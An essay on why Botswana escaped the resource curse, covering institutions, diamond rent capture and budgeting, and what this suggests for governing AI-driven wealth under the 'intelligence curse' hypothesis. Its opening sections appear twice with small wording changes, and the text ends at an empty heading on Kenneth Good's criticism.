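# Botswana as an exception to the resource curse, and what it shows about governing wealth from AI

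## The resource curse, the "intelligence curse" and the place of exceptions

Botswana, a landlocked country in southern Africa, was one of the poorest countries in the world when it became independent from Britain in 1966. Prospectors found diamonds there the following year, and its economy then grew quickly for decades under elected governments. Economists came to regard it as the standard African exception to the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have slower growth, worse government or less democracy than other countries. The size and causes of this tendency remain in dispute.

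Some writers have lately extended the idea of the resource curse to artificial intelligence. They expect states and companies that live on income from AI to neglect ordinary people, much as some oil states do, because they will no longer need people's work. If the comparison holds, the countries that escaped the curse may show how a public can keep hold of wealth that comes from a few mines or data centres.

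### The incentive behind the curse

In economics, rent is income above what it takes to keep a resource or an asset in production. Suppose a diamond sells for $100, and finding, digging and sorting it costs $40, including an ordinary return for investors. The remaining $60 is rent. A government can take most of it and the mine will still operate, which makes rent an unusually easy source of revenue. A rentier state gets most of its revenue from rents and little from taxing its citizens' work.

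Economists have proposed several mechanisms for the curse. The one that matters for AI is that resource revenue can remove a government's financial reason to invest in its people. In an invented example that ignores interest, a government collects 20% of wages and spends $1,000 per pupil on schooling that adds $10,000 to each pupil's lifetime earnings. It gets $2,000 back in tax. If the government instead lives on oil and collects only 2% of wages, it gets back $200 and loses $800 on every pupil, even though the schooling raises the pupil's earnings by just as much.

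Resource rents also weaken citizens' bargaining power. A government that depends on taxes has to worry about citizens who hide their income, emigrate, or demand a say in return for paying. A government that depends on oil can ignore most of this while the wells are pumping, and it has money to spend on patronage and police. Torvik (2009), in *Why do some resource-abundant countries succeed while others do not?*, reviews related models. In some, rents help dictators buy off challengers. In others, rents cause trouble under elections too, because they make office more valuable, and incumbents respond by expanding the public payroll or starting projects that win votes but are poor investments. Citizens who pay no tax can still vote and threaten revolt, and much depends on how effective those powers are.

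### What institutions change

"For every Nigeria or Venezuela there is a Norway or a Botswana," writes Torvik, who finds the variation in outcomes among resource-rich countries more interesting than the average. *Institutions and the Resource Curse* (2006), which he wrote earlier with Mehlum and Moene, is one of the main attempts to explain that variation. It argues that resources hurt growth where institutions reward people for grabbing the rent, and help it where institutions reward production.

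In their model, an entrepreneur is either a producer, who runs a firm, or a grabber, who works full time to capture resource income. The quality of institutions is a number λ between 0 and 1, equal to a producer's share of that income divided by a grabber's share. When λ is 0, grabbers take all of the income, and when λ is 1, a producer and a grabber get equal shares, so nobody gains by specialising in grabbing.

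Suppose that all N entrepreneurs produce, that each earns a profit π from doing so, and that the country's total rent is R. An entrepreneur who goes on producing gets π + R/N. One who switches to grabbing gets R/(λN). The two payoffs are equal when

λ* = R / (R + Nπ)

and if institutions are worse than λ*, some people will grab. When rents are as large as all the profits from production, λ* is 0.5. When they are nine times as large, it is 0.9. A bigger windfall therefore needs better institutions to contain it. The model also explains how a windfall can leave a country poorer. Each entrepreneur who gives up production takes away demand for everyone else's goods, and once grabbing has begun, the income lost in this way exceeds the income that additional resources bring in.

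Mehlum and his co-authors tested the idea on 87 countries, using data from Jeffrey Sachs and Andrew Warner's influential earlier work on the curse. Sachs and Warner had found that resources did little to damage institutions, and so dismissed institutional damage as an explanation for the curse. Mehlum and his co-authors reply that institutions can still determine whether a country suffers from the curse, even if resources don't damage them.

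Their regression explains average yearly growth in GDP per head between 1965 and 1990. It controls for initial income, openness to trade and investment. Resource abundance is the share of primary exports (farm products as well as oil and minerals) in national income in 1970. Institutional quality is an index from 0 to 1 that averages ratings for the rule of law, the bureaucracy, corruption, the risk of expropriation and the risk that a government repudiates its contracts. The new ingredient is an interaction term, resource abundance multiplied by institutional quality, which allows the effect of resources to differ from country to country. The estimate is

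effect of resources on growth = −14.34 + 15.40 × institutional quality

The effect is zero at a score of 0.93 (14.34/15.40). By this estimate, only 15 of the 87 countries score high enough to escape the curse, and all 15 are rich industrial countries.

Botswana scores 0.70, the highest in Africa and between South Africa and Spain, but well short of 0.93. With that score, the formula gives −3.56, so additional resource exports worth 10% of national income would lower growth by about 0.36 percentage points a year. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's opening page, which lists Botswana among the resource-rich growth winners.

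Part of the trouble is that the export data come from 1970, when the diamond money had barely begun to arrive and primary exports came to 5% of Botswana's national income. Botswana therefore counts as resource-poor in the regression and is missing from the 42 resource-rich countries whose growth the paper plots. The kind of resource makes a larger difference. When Mehlum and colleagues run the regression on minerals alone, both coefficients grow in size, and the effect of minerals on growth becomes −17.71 + 29.43 × institutional quality. This effect is zero when institutional quality is 0.60, a threshold the paper does not calculate. Botswana is above it, as are 32 other countries, including Chile and Malaysia.

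The table below applies both formulas to four countries from Mehlum and colleagues' data. The last two columns give the change in yearly growth, in percentage points, if resources rise by 10% of national income.

| Country | Institutional score | Income in 1965 (Botswana = 1) | Yearly growth, 1965–1990 | Effect, all primary exports | Effect, minerals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 0.31 | 1.0 | 1.9% | −0.96 | −0.86 |
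| Zambia | 0.41 | 1.8 | −1.9% | −0.80 | −0.56 |
| Botswana | 0.70 | 1.0 | 5.7% | −0.36 | +0.29 |
| Norway | 0.96 | 9.0 | 3.1% | +0.04 | +1.05 |

I would not lean on either break-even score.

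## The resource curse, the "intelligence curse" and the place of exceptions

Botswana, a landlocked country in southern Africa, was one of the poorest countries in the world when it became independent from Britain in 1966. Prospectors found diamonds there the following year, and its economy then grew quickly for decades under elected governments. Economists came to regard it as the standard African exception to the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have slower growth, worse government or less democracy than other countries. The size and causes of this tendency remain in dispute.

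Some writers have recently extended the idea of the resource curse to artificial intelligence. They expect states and companies that live on income from AI to neglect ordinary people, much as some oil states do, because they will no longer need people's work. If the comparison holds, the countries that escaped the curse are worth studying because they may show how a public can keep hold of wealth that comes from a few mines or data centres.

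### The incentive behind the curse

In economics, rent is income above what it takes to keep a resource or an asset in production. Suppose a diamond sells for $100, and finding, digging and sorting it costs $40, including an ordinary return for investors. The remaining $60 is rent. A government can take most of it and the mine will still operate, which makes rent an unusually easy source of revenue. A rentier state gets most of its revenue from rents and little from taxing its citizens' work.

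Economists have proposed several mechanisms for the resource curse. The one that matters for AI is that a government living on resource income gains less from investing in its people. In an invented example that ignores interest, a treasury collects 20% of wages and spends $1,000 on schooling for each pupil, which adds $10,000 to the pupil's lifetime earnings. The treasury gets $2,000 back. If the state lives on oil instead and collects only 2% of wages, it gets back $200 and loses $800 per pupil. The schooling still adds $10,000 to the pupil's earnings, but the state no longer has a financial reason to pay for it.

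Resource rents also weaken citizens' bargaining power. A government that depends on taxes has to worry about citizens who hide their income, emigrate, or demand a say in return for paying. Oil revenue lets a government ignore most of this while the wells are pumping, and gives it money to spend on patronage and police. *Why do some resource-abundant countries succeed while others do not?* (Torvik 2009) reviews models along these lines. In some, rents help dictators buy off challengers. In others, rents cause trouble under elections too, because they make office more valuable, and incumbents respond by expanding the public payroll or starting projects that are poor investments but win votes. Citizens who pay no tax can still vote or threaten revolt, and much depends on how much power that gives them.

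### What institutions change

Torvik writes that "for every Nigeria or Venezuela there is a Norway or a Botswana," and he finds the variation among resource-rich countries more interesting than their average. In *Institutions and the Resource Curse* (2006), an earlier paper and one of the main attempts to explain this variation, Mehlum, Moene and Torvik argue that resources hurt growth where institutions reward grabbing the rent, and help it where institutions reward production.

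In their model, an entrepreneur either produces, by running a firm, or grabs, by working full time to get hold of resource income. Institutional quality, λ, is a producer's share of the rent divided by a grabber's share, and ranges from 0 to 1. At λ = 0 grabbers take all the rent, while at λ = 1 a producer gets as much of it as a grabber, so nobody gains by specialising in grabbing.

Suppose that all N entrepreneurs produce, that each earns a profit π from doing so, and that the country's total rent is R. An entrepreneur who goes on producing gets π + R/N. One who switches to grabbing gets R/(λN). The two payoffs are equal when

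λ* = R / (R + Nπ)

and if institutions are worse than λ*, some people will grab. When rents are as large as all the profits from production, λ* is 0.5. When they are nine times as large, it is 0.9. A bigger windfall therefore needs better institutions to contain it. The model also explains how a windfall can leave a country poorer. Each entrepreneur who gives up production takes away demand for everyone else's goods, and once grabbing has begun, the income lost in this way exceeds the income that additional resources bring in.

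The three economists tested the idea on 87 countries, using data that Jeffrey Sachs and Andrew Warner had assembled for their influential earlier work on the curse. Sachs and Warner had found that resources did little to damage institutions, and had dismissed such damage as an explanation for the curse. Mehlum and colleagues reply that institutions can determine how resources affect an economy even if resources don't damage those institutions.

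Their regression explains average yearly growth in GDP per head between 1965 and 1990. It controls for initial income, openness to trade and investment. Resource abundance is the share of primary exports (farm products as well as oil and minerals) in national income in 1970. Institutional quality is an index from 0 to 1 that averages ratings for the rule of law, the bureaucracy, corruption, the risk of expropriation and the risk that a government repudiates its contracts. The new ingredient is an interaction term, resource abundance multiplied by institutional quality, which allows the effect of resources to differ from country to country. The estimate is

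effect of resources on growth = −14.34 + 15.40 × institutional quality

The effect is zero at a score of 0.93 (14.34/15.40). By this estimate, only 15 of the 87 countries score high enough to escape the curse, and all of them are rich and industrialized.

Botswana scores 0.70, which is the highest score in Africa and falls between South Africa's and Spain's, but is well below 0.93. For that score, the formula gives −3.56, which means that additional resource exports worth 10% of national income would lower growth by about 0.36 percentage points a year. This result fits poorly with the paper's opening page, which lists Botswana among the resource-rich growth winners.

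Part of the trouble is that the data date from 1970, when the diamond money had barely begun to arrive and Botswana's primary exports came to 5% of national income. The regression therefore treats Botswana as resource-poor, and it is missing from the paper's plot of growth in 42 resource-rich countries. The kind of resource makes a larger difference. When Mehlum and colleagues run the regression on minerals alone, both coefficients grow, and the effect on growth becomes −17.71 + 29.43 × institutional quality. This crosses zero at an institutional quality of 0.60, though they do not calculate that figure. Botswana scores above it, as do 32 other countries, including Chile and Malaysia.

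The table shows the results of both formulas for four countries in Mehlum and colleagues' data. The last two columns give the change in yearly growth, in percentage points, when resources rise by 10% of national income.

| Country | Institutional score | Income in 1965 (Botswana = 1) | Yearly growth, 1965–1990 | Effect, all primary exports | Effect, minerals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 0.31 | 1.0 | 1.9% | −0.96 | −0.86 |
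| Zambia | 0.41 | 1.8 | −1.9% | −0.80 | −0.56 |
| Botswana | 0.70 | 1.0 | 5.7% | −0.36 | +0.29 |
| Norway | 0.96 | 9.0 | 3.1% | +0.04 | +1.05 |

Neither break-even score is very reliable. The interaction terms have wide margins of error, and when the economists leave out African countries the term is no longer significant at the 5% level. Fast growth may also have improved a country's institutional ratings. In 2009 Torvik wrote that economists still did not know how far, if at all, resources cause slow growth. But if the mineral estimate is roughly right, a country that depends on diamonds can manage with institutions much worse than Norway's. That would be some reason to hope that fairly ordinary governments could handle a windfall from AI.

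### From oil to AI

Luke Drago named the AI version of the argument in a January 2025 blog post, *The Intelligence Curse*, and developed it with Rudolf Laine in a series of essays under the same title that April. Drago and Laine (2025) start from labour-replacing AI, meaning AI that does nearly all paid human work better or more cheaply than people do. They argue that states and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in money, as taxpayers or employees, and can threaten a ruler's hold on power, by voting or by revolt. Drago and Laine use "intelligence curse" to mean the loss of the incentive to invest in people once AI brings in the money.

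"The Intelligence Curse" treats AI as more like oil than like the plough or the computer. AI takes immense capital to develop, and control will probably rest with a few labs, the states that host them, and the suppliers of chips, robots and electricity. Whoever collects the income will not need a productive population to keep it coming. Drago's January post also compared AI to a new fuel displacing an old one, as coal displaced wood, with people as the fuel being displaced. The April version drops this comparison.

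AI rents are the lasting income above cost that goes to whoever controls advanced AI, its chips or its data centres. Drago and Laine expect AI companies to collect this income by selling to every other business, and governments to depend on taxing those companies. They write that the curse is taking hold when the revenue of ordinary states starts to look like that of resource exporters. In 2022 corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, while oil supplies about 30% of Norway's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. In reply to the objection that parents will always want human teachers, they say that the demand may well survive but the state will lose its reason to fund the school.

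They expect the intelligence curse to be stronger than the resource curse. Oil runs out, or its customers find a substitute, so even a complacent oil state has some reason to build other industries and train people to work in them. That reason is weaker with AI, which does not run out and keeps improving. An oil state also needs human clerks, managers and soldiers, whereas AI and robots could take over the bureaucracy and the army as well as the rest of the economy. A ruler would then need far fewer people to obey orders.

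The 2006 model can help show how good institutions would need to be in this case, although it was not designed with AI in mind. If AI rents grew while profits from all other production shrank, λ* would approach 1, and only near-perfect institutions would keep people from fighting over the rent.

The forecast depends on how strongly incentives influence governments, and Drago and Laine concede that cultures and institutions have a lot of inertia. Their evidence for this influence comes from older history as well as from oil. Bronze was scarce, so bronze weapons equipped a small warrior elite that dominated everyone else. Power spread out again when iron, which was plentiful, made it possible to arm whole infantries. These examples make the direction of the pressure plausible, but they provide little evidence of how fast it works or how long a well-run state could withstand it.

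### Norway, Oman and the missing case

Drago and Laine think a state can break the resource curse mainly by building institutions good enough to manage the resource for the public, or by diversifying into industries that employ many people. They doubt that governments will bother to diversify once AI can do the work, because the AI income will not run out. So they want to start earlier, with technology that keeps people economically useful for as long as possible. They also want stronger democracies, and they suggest a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund) that would own stakes in highly automated companies and pay a set share to citizens. They do not expect institutions to last on their own if incentives work against them.

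"The Intelligence Curse" uses Norway as its model of good institutions and values the country's oil fund at over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 a person. It calls this path "narrow and ever-shrinking". Before it found oil, Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905, with a capable bureaucracy, working courts and an attentive press. The essay also cites research by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, while those that were already fairly democratic avoided the damage. Few countries can copy Norway's head start, and a country that discovers its windfall first has no time to build such institutions beforehand.

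Norway is also a weak test because its government never lost the ordinary fiscal reasons to educate people and keep them in work. Drago and Laine list it among the rentier states, but by their own figure about 70% of its revenue comes from sources other than oil. Norway shows what a rich democracy can do with a large windfall, which is easier than governing well when the windfall is most of the state's revenue.

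Oman is closer to that harder situation, and its record is surprisingly good. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Each country had resource rents of just over $8,000 a person between 1995 and 2014, and each had lived under a single autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, compared with a Middle East average of 32. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell from 263 to 109, and most of the population stayed in abject poverty.

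The comparison rules out the crude version of the curse, in which citizens of oil autocracies are destitute as a matter of course. The Omani figures are inconsistent with the claim that most Omanis live in abject poverty. Drago seems to have softened his position. In January he wrote that rentier states produce such poverty "in most cases", and in April he changed this to "in many cases".

Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to rulers' fear of revolt. Rulers want to stay in power and, within that limit, to enrich themselves, so they share the rents when a revolt looks likely and keep them when it does not. Drago and Laine accept this explanation for the Gulf monarchies but reject it as a model for AI. They argue that rulers still have an incentive to neglect their people, and that a regime that has bought off its people can return to repression. AI surveillance and cheap armed drones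 could also make revolt hopeless, which would remove the rulers' reason to share. They conclude that democracy is probably a precondition for escaping the curse.

Oman's savings record casts doubt on whether it escaped the resource curse at all. Torvik compares countries' savings rates after subtracting the value of the oil, gas, minerals and timber they extract. Extracting a resource is like selling a flat, which makes the seller poorer unless they save the money. Between 1972 and 2000 Oman's adjusted rate averaged −26.6% of national income, so the country was using up its wealth while its people lived better. Norway's averaged 17% and Botswana's 33%, the highest of the countries he lists, though he warns that saving may be a result of success as much as a cause.

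Drago and Laine never mention Botswana in their series on the intelligence curse, nor does Drago in his January post. When a host of the Limitless Podcast asked them about resource-rich countries that look after their citizens, the conversation covered Norway, Canada, the United Arab Emirates, Australia and Oman. The omission is odd, because economists writing about the resource curse bring up Botswana on the first page of their papers.

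Botswana's case matters because it had almost none of Norway's advantages. In 1965 Norway's income per economically active person was about nine times Botswana's. Nigeria is a fairer comparison, since it started level with Botswana. By 1990 income per head had roughly quadrupled in Botswana but had risen by only about 60% in Nigeria. In neighbouring Zambia, which had started well ahead because of its copper, it had fallen by more than a third. Diamonds were also an unpromising resource. Torvik cites work by Boschini and colleagues which found that, in badly governed countries, diamonds harm growth more than any other resource. And when prospectors found them, Botswana had been a state for only a year and had very few trained officials. If institutions explain Botswana's growth, a country can build them late, starting with very little, even when it already expects the wealth.

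## How Botswana brought diamond income under public control

When Britain left in 1966, Botswana had 12 kilometres of paved road, 22 university graduates and about 100 secondary school graduates, according to *An African Success Story* (Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson, 2001). British transfers paid for half of government spending, and an abattoir was almost the only industry. *'Fancy Figures and Ugly Facts' in Botswana's Rapid Economic Growth* (Manatsha and Maharajan, 2009) puts GDP per person at US$80.

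Income per person then grew by 7.7% a year from 1965 to 1998, which Acemoglu and his co-authors call the fastest growth in the world over that period. At that rate, income grows more than elevenfold in 33 years. Other data show slower growth, at 5.7% a year up to 1990 in Mehlum and colleagues' regression and 7.0% from 1966 to 1999 in the World Bank's *Botswana's Success*. Even at 7.0%, Botswana grew faster than Singapore (6.2%) and South Korea (6.1%) over the same years.

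Diamonds helped Botswana, and by about 2000 they made up some 40% of the country's output. But Angola, Sierra Leone and Zaire were also rich in minerals, and armed groups there fought over the revenue, which did not happen in Botswana.

### Where the institutions came from

Acemoglu and colleagues attribute Botswana's growth to good policies, and those policies to what they call institutions of private property. These are rules that protect investors' property, including from the state and the elite. They must protect a broad cross-section of society, so rules that protect only a few big landowners do not qualify.

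The economists estimate how income in 1995 rises with investors' protection against expropriation across former European colonies, and Botswana's income is very close to what this relationship predicts. They conclude that its income largely reflects its institutions and does not follow directly from its diamonds. The comparison can't support that conclusion, because the protection scores cover 1985 to 1995, after two decades of fast growth that may have raised them. For other colonies, the economists address this problem by using the death rates of early Europeans there to isolate the older part of institutional quality, but they had no such death rates for Botswana.

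The statistics also don't explain why Botswana's institutions were good. Even after the economists allow for things like geography, ethnic divisions and colonial history, Botswana's protection score is much higher than they would expect. In one version, the difference is larger than the gap between the United States and Ethiopia. So they turned to history and proposed a combination of five causes.

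The oldest is the kgotla, an assembly of the Tswana, the people Botswana is named after. The men of a community discussed public business there, and the chief heard court cases. It was supposed to be advisory, but commoners could criticise the chief there. The anthropologist Isaac Schapera found that the Tswana brought almost every public matter to an assembly, whereas some neighbouring peoples usually held assemblies only for great ceremonies. This is good evidence that chiefs had to listen. It is harder to know how far the kgotla limited what chiefs did, because many commoners kept cattle on loan from chiefs and nobles and owed them political support in return.

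The second cause is light colonial rule. Britain took the territory in 1885 mainly to keep out Germans and Boers, and its high commissioner recommended "doing as little in the way of administration or settlement as possible". Acemoglu and colleagues argue that the kgotla survived as a result. Their best evidence is Lesotho, whose people are closely related to the Tswana and had the same assemblies. Wars with the Boers and British policy concentrated power there in a paramount chief, and in 1970 the leader of the ruling party staged a coup after it lost an election. Light rule was not enough by itself. Britain also left Somalia's clans largely alone, but the clans had no comparable check on their leaders, and their rivalries came to dominate politics.

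At independence, the Botswana Democratic Party (BDP) came to power. It was a coalition of chiefs, cattle owners, teachers and civil servants, and it won every election in the period. Its leader, Seretse Khama, was heir to the chieftaincy of the Bangwato, the largest Tswana group. As many as two-thirds of the members of the early National Assembly owned medium or large herds, so politicians themselves profited from secure property, rural roads and cattle vaccines. The state meat board paid ranchers well, while similar boards elsewhere in Africa underpaid farmers. The evidence for this third cause is fairly strong, but politicians in Côte d'Ivoire had similar stakes in coffee and cocoa and still adopted damaging policies. And by the mid-1970s diamonds brought in far more than cattle, so ranching interests cannot explain why the elite did not take the diamond money for itself.

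Acemoglu and colleagues argue that the diamonds gave everyone in power a reason to keep order. The BDP's coalition was broad enough to spread the income among the main groups, and each group had more to lose from a fight than it could hope to win. This is the most speculative part of their account. In Mehlum and colleagues' model, larger rents make grabbing more attractive, so the argument works only if the other restraints were already in place. Botswana had less than a decade between independence and the first large diamond revenues.

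The fifth cause is the decisions made by Khama, president until he died in 1980, and by Quett Masire, his deputy and successor. For example, after the BDP lost ground in the 1969 election, it launched a rural building programme before the next election.

The economists call all of this a conjecture. They could not test many of the causes statistically because they could not measure them, so they compared Botswana with four other African countries. The comparisons suggest that no single cause is enough, because Lesotho had the kgotla, Somalia had light colonial rule and Côte d'Ivoire had an elite with money in farming. But because Botswana is the only success among these countries and had all five causes, nobody can tell which of them were necessary.

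### From the mine to the treasury

The Mines and Minerals Act of 1967 transferred mineral rights from the tribes to the national government. The main diamond deposits were under Bangwato land, so Khama's people gave up the most. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a biography of Khama for the view that he and De Beers, the company that ran the world diamond cartel, probably knew about the likely deposits before independence. If so, he knew what his people were losing, though he was also giving it to a state he governed. Acemoglu and colleagues think the tribes might otherwise have fought over the mines, which is plausible but impossible to check.

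Khama also made it hard for the chiefs to win the rights back. The constitution gave them a House of Chiefs with no real power over legislation, and laws passed in 1965 and 1970 allowed the president to remove a chief. This doesn't quite fit an explanation based on traditional limits on rulers. Khama owed much of his authority to the chieftaincy, and he used that authority to build a strong central state.

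De Beers did the mining. In 1975, once it was clear how productive the mines were, the government invoked a clause in the original agreement to renegotiate it and secured a 50% share of the profits. The government and De Beers each own half of the mining company, Debswana. Because the contract provided for new talks, the government could improve its terms without seizing property.

The state owns half of the company but receives more than half of the rent, because it collects royalties and taxes before the owners divide what is left. In the earlier example, a diamond sells for $100 and carries $60 of rent. If the royalty is 10% of the price and the profit tax is 40% (both rates are invented), the state first collects $10 in royalties. It then collects $20 in tax on the remaining $50, and receives half of the last $30 as a $15 dividend. In total, the state receives $45, or three-quarters of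 the rent.

The African Development Bank's *Botswana's Mineral Revenues, Expenditure and Savings Policy* (2016) estimates that the state captured 95% of the country's mineral rents between 1983 and 2014. The share depends on what counts as a normal return on mining capital, and the estimate excludes profits from later stages of the diamond trade. At their peak, minerals supplied 60% of government revenue, about twice oil's share in Norway. This dependence made Botswana a rentier state in a way that Norway is not.

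### Plans, savings and the budget index

Mineral revenue goes into the same account as ordinary taxes, and the main restraint on spending it has been the planning system. Since just before independence, the government has drawn up a national development plan every five or six years. Parliament has to approve the plan, which lists every development project with its total estimated cost. A ministry cannot spend money on a project outside the plan, or on anything that parliament has left out of the annual budget. Adding a project to the plan or raising the total cost of an existing one requires a mid-term review or a separate vote in parliament.

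The government also has a principle about what diamond money should pay for. Because selling diamonds uses up an asset, the proceeds should go into other assets that can bring in income when the diamonds are gone. Economists know a strict version of this as the Hartwick rule. Botswana has traditionally tracked its own compliance with the Sustainable Budget Index:

index = non-investment spending / non-mineral revenue

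At 1 or below, ordinary revenue covers all ordinary spending, leaving the diamond income for investment or saving. Above 1, the government is spending some diamond income on running costs.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a government collects $45 million from diamonds and $55 million from everything else. It spends $50 million on clerks, police and upkeep, invests $40 million and saves $10 million. The index is 50/55, or 0.91. If it gives the clerks and police a $10 million raise instead of saving that money, the index rises to 60/55, or 1.09, and diamonds pay for $5 million of running costs.

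The index depends heavily on what counts as investment. Suppose $25 million of the $40 million went to salaries for teachers and nurses, which Botswana counts as investment in human capital. If these salaries counted as ordinary spending, the index for the original budget would be 75/55, or 1.36.

The result for Botswana's real budgets depends just as much on what counts as investment. The African Development Bank gives totals for 1983/84 to 2014/15, and dividing them gives an index of 0.81 for the whole period, although the yearly figure was above 1 from 2001 to 2005. Under the Bank's stricter count, which treats health care and welfare programmes as ordinary spending, the index is 0.99. Counting all education spending as ordinary too would raise it to 1.38, but that is too strict, because the education total includes school buildings. So whether Botswana turned its diamonds into other assets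 depends largely on how much lasting value its education spending created. The Bank has some doubts about this, because employers still complain of skills shortages while many educated young people are out of work.

No law requires the government to keep the index at or below 1, and parliament can pass any budget it likes. The Pula Fund, which dates from 1994 (IMF 2024), saves part of the diamond income in foreign assets. The government has a claim on part of the fund, up to the value of the budget surpluses it has saved. No rule requires it to deposit a fixed share of mineral revenue, and no law limits how much it can withdraw in a given period. The fund is meant both to steady the economy in bad years and to provide an income after the diamonds run out, but the government has never set aside a separate portion for the second purpose. The IMF (2024) wants Botswana to adopt a binding fiscal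 rule and a new fund.

This arrangement worked well while governments were cautious. They ran 15 budget surpluses in a row from 1983/84, and their net financial savings reached 115% of GDP in the late 1990s. They then spent part of the savings on a pension fund for government employees, and much more on covering deficits after the 2008 financial crisis. By 2011 savings were down to 14% of GDP. Savings recovered somewhat by 2015, but still equalled only about a tenth of the mineral revenue received since 1983. The Bank matches most of the rest to spending on education (46%) and physical investment (43%).

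Between 1967 and 1991, the number of secondary pupils grew from 1,854 to 73,909, and the length of tarmac roads from 7 kilometres to 4,200. Diamond income weakened the government's financial reason to pay for schools, but for decades other pressures, probably including elections, outweighed this.

The system also benefited from a favorable market. De Beers's cartel kept prices high, and *The Absence of Inter-Group Violence in Botswana* (2019) points out that an unusually stable diamond market spared the country the shocks that most resource exporters suffer. In a rare interruption in the early 1980s, Botswana could not sell any diamonds for six months because of an effort to hold up the price, but the government did not cut spending.

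### Leaders, older states and foreign officials

Beaulier (2003) argues in *Explaining Botswana's Success* that Acemoglu and colleagues give history too much credit. He asks why Botswana was one of the poorest countries in the world before independence if the kgotla restrained the elite so well. He also disputes that colonial rule was light. In 1899 Britain introduced a hut tax of one pound, which pushed many men into the South African mines, and by 1943 nearly half of working-age men were away. Acemoglu and colleagues describe the same tax and migration, so the disagreement is partly over what "light" means. Britain badly disrupted work and family life but left the chiefs and their assemblies mostly in place.

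Beaulier thinks the policies of Khama's government mattered most. Beaulier believes that studying at Fort Hare in South Africa and then at Oxford made Khama friendlier to markets and Western law than other African leaders of his time. Leadership explains the timing better than the kgotla does, since the assemblies were already generations old in 1966 and the growth was new. But diamonds and self-government were also new, and one leader's outlook does not explain why the policies outlived him.

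Beaulier's description of those policies is also hard to reconcile with the diamond accounts. He writes that Botswana attracted investors by lowering mining taxes to 10%. That may be true of one levy, but mining taxes overall were not low, since the state captured 95% of the rent. In the African Development Bank's view, Botswana offered investors predictability instead. The government was not small either, since it spent about 40% of GDP. Taylor (2003), in *'Ditiro Tsa Ditlhabololo'*, draws almost the opposite lesson from Botswana's growth, that poor countries should keep a competent state and not dismantle it.

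Beaulier also offers a less personal explanation, with Subrick, in *The Political Foundations of Development*. They argue that the government had little reason to prey on its citizens because the public goods it provided made them unlikely to revolt. Eibl and Hertog argue that Oman's rulers shared the oil money because they did fear a revolt. If both accounts are right, the level of threat alone does not predict how a government will behave.

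Robinson and Parsons (2006), in *State Formation and Governance in Botswana*, look further back, at how the country came to have a state that ran on law and rules. James Robinson also co-wrote the paper with Acemoglu. Robinson and Parsons argue that Tswana leaders deliberately modernised their small states to stay independent, first of the Boers, then of Cecil Rhodes's British South Africa Company, and finally of the Union of South Africa. These states also absorbed outsiders such as the Kalanga. Acemoglu and colleagues report that probably no more than half of the population is Tswana by origin, though 85% speak Setswana.

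This history explains better than Khama's leadership why so few groups fought for control of the new state and why it stayed stable after he died. It explains less about minerals, because a government could not learn how to bargain with De Beers from a tradition of cattle-owning chiefs. *Botswana as a Role Model for Country Success* also traces the country's success to 200 years of Tswana state-building, but credits later leaders with adapting what they inherited, a view fairly close to Beaulier's.

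Planning and bargaining required trained people, and in 1965 only a quarter of the 1,023 civil servants were Batswana (citizens of Botswana). Many other new African governments replaced their foreign officials quickly, but Khama warned against "localizing the public service too quickly". The 1966 plan set a 1991 deadline for phasing out the expatriates, which Botswana missed.

*Copying informal institutions* (2017) provides some evidence that keeping expatriate officials mattered. At independence, all of Britain's African colonies adopted the same constitutional safeguards for a politically neutral civil service, but some followed them much more closely than others. Countries where more British officers stayed on tended to follow them more closely. Differences in compensation payments explain much of the variation in how many stayed, which makes it less likely that officers simply stayed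 where government was already good. Retired officers also said in interviews that their presence had helped local colleagues accept the rules, though they are not neutral witnesses. The study covers British Africa as a whole, so it cannot show how much difference the officers made in Botswana. But expatriates are the best explanation of how a country with 22 graduates could run a planning system and negotiate with De Beers. They do not explain why Botswana's politicians took their advice, which still has to be explained by Khama or the older Tswana states.

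## How accountable Botswana's government was, and what the diamond slump has shown

Writers who call Botswana a success may mean that its economy grew, that officials managed the diamond money honestly, or that citizens had real power over their rulers. These do not have to go together. Singapore, for example, grew almost as fast under an honest government whose ruling party has never lost an election. In Botswana, the evidence is strongest for growth and, at least before 2024, weakest for the power of citizens.

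### Who shared in the growth

GDP per person was about $80 at independence and $7,678 in 2024, according to the IMF's *Botswana 2025 Article IV Consultation* (2025) for the later figure. Neither figure is adjusted for inflation. Unemployment was 27.6% in early 2024, and 38.2% among young people. Diamond mines employ few people, so most diamond income reached households through the state, as public jobs, schools, clinics and pensions.

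Botswana's Gini coefficient, which would be 0 if everyone had the same and 1 if one person had everything, was about 0.53 in 2015–16 by the World Bank's estimate, one of the highest in the world. The Institute for Security Studies' *Turning diamonds into development* presents Botswana as a model for other African countries, but even in its most favourable scenario, 41.9% of the population would still live on less than $6.85 a day in 2043.

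AIDS undid much of what growth had done for people's health. By about 2000, roughly a quarter of adults under 50 had HIV, and life expectancy had fallen by more than a decade. The epidemic devastated the whole region, so it would be unfair to blame the government for most of this. In 2002 Botswana began Africa's first national programme of free HIV treatment, with help from foreign donors. A national survey in 2021 found that about 95% of adults with HIV knew they had it, and nearly all of those were on treatment that worked. Few governments with so many infected citizens could have paid for or organised treatment on this scale.

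### How honestly the state handled the money

Botswana put its diamond income through the ordinary budget rather than hidden accounts, which the Institute for Security Studies considers a main reason the public trusted the government with the money. Since the late 1990s, Transparency International has usually ranked Botswana as the least corrupt country on the African mainland in its index of perceived corruption. But there were scandals. In 1992 the vice-president and another minister resigned after an inquiry into land deals near the capital, and the government set up an anti-corruption agency two years later.

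The government's agreements with De Beers stayed confidential. Citizens could follow how the government planned to spend the diamond money, but they could not check whether it had negotiated good terms for the diamonds.

Financial management has also worsened. Faults in the government's accounting software left the finance ministry unable to monitor spending properly, and in November 2025 the ministry had still not finalised its accounts for either of the two previous financial years. *Structural Reforms to Support Fiscal Consolidation, Botswana* (Meyer Cirkel, 2025) lists weakened fiscal institutions among the causes of the country's deficits, alongside falling diamond revenue and rigid spending. Without finished accounts, the public would find theft harder to detect, though none of this is evidence of theft on a large scale.

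### Kenneth Good's criticism

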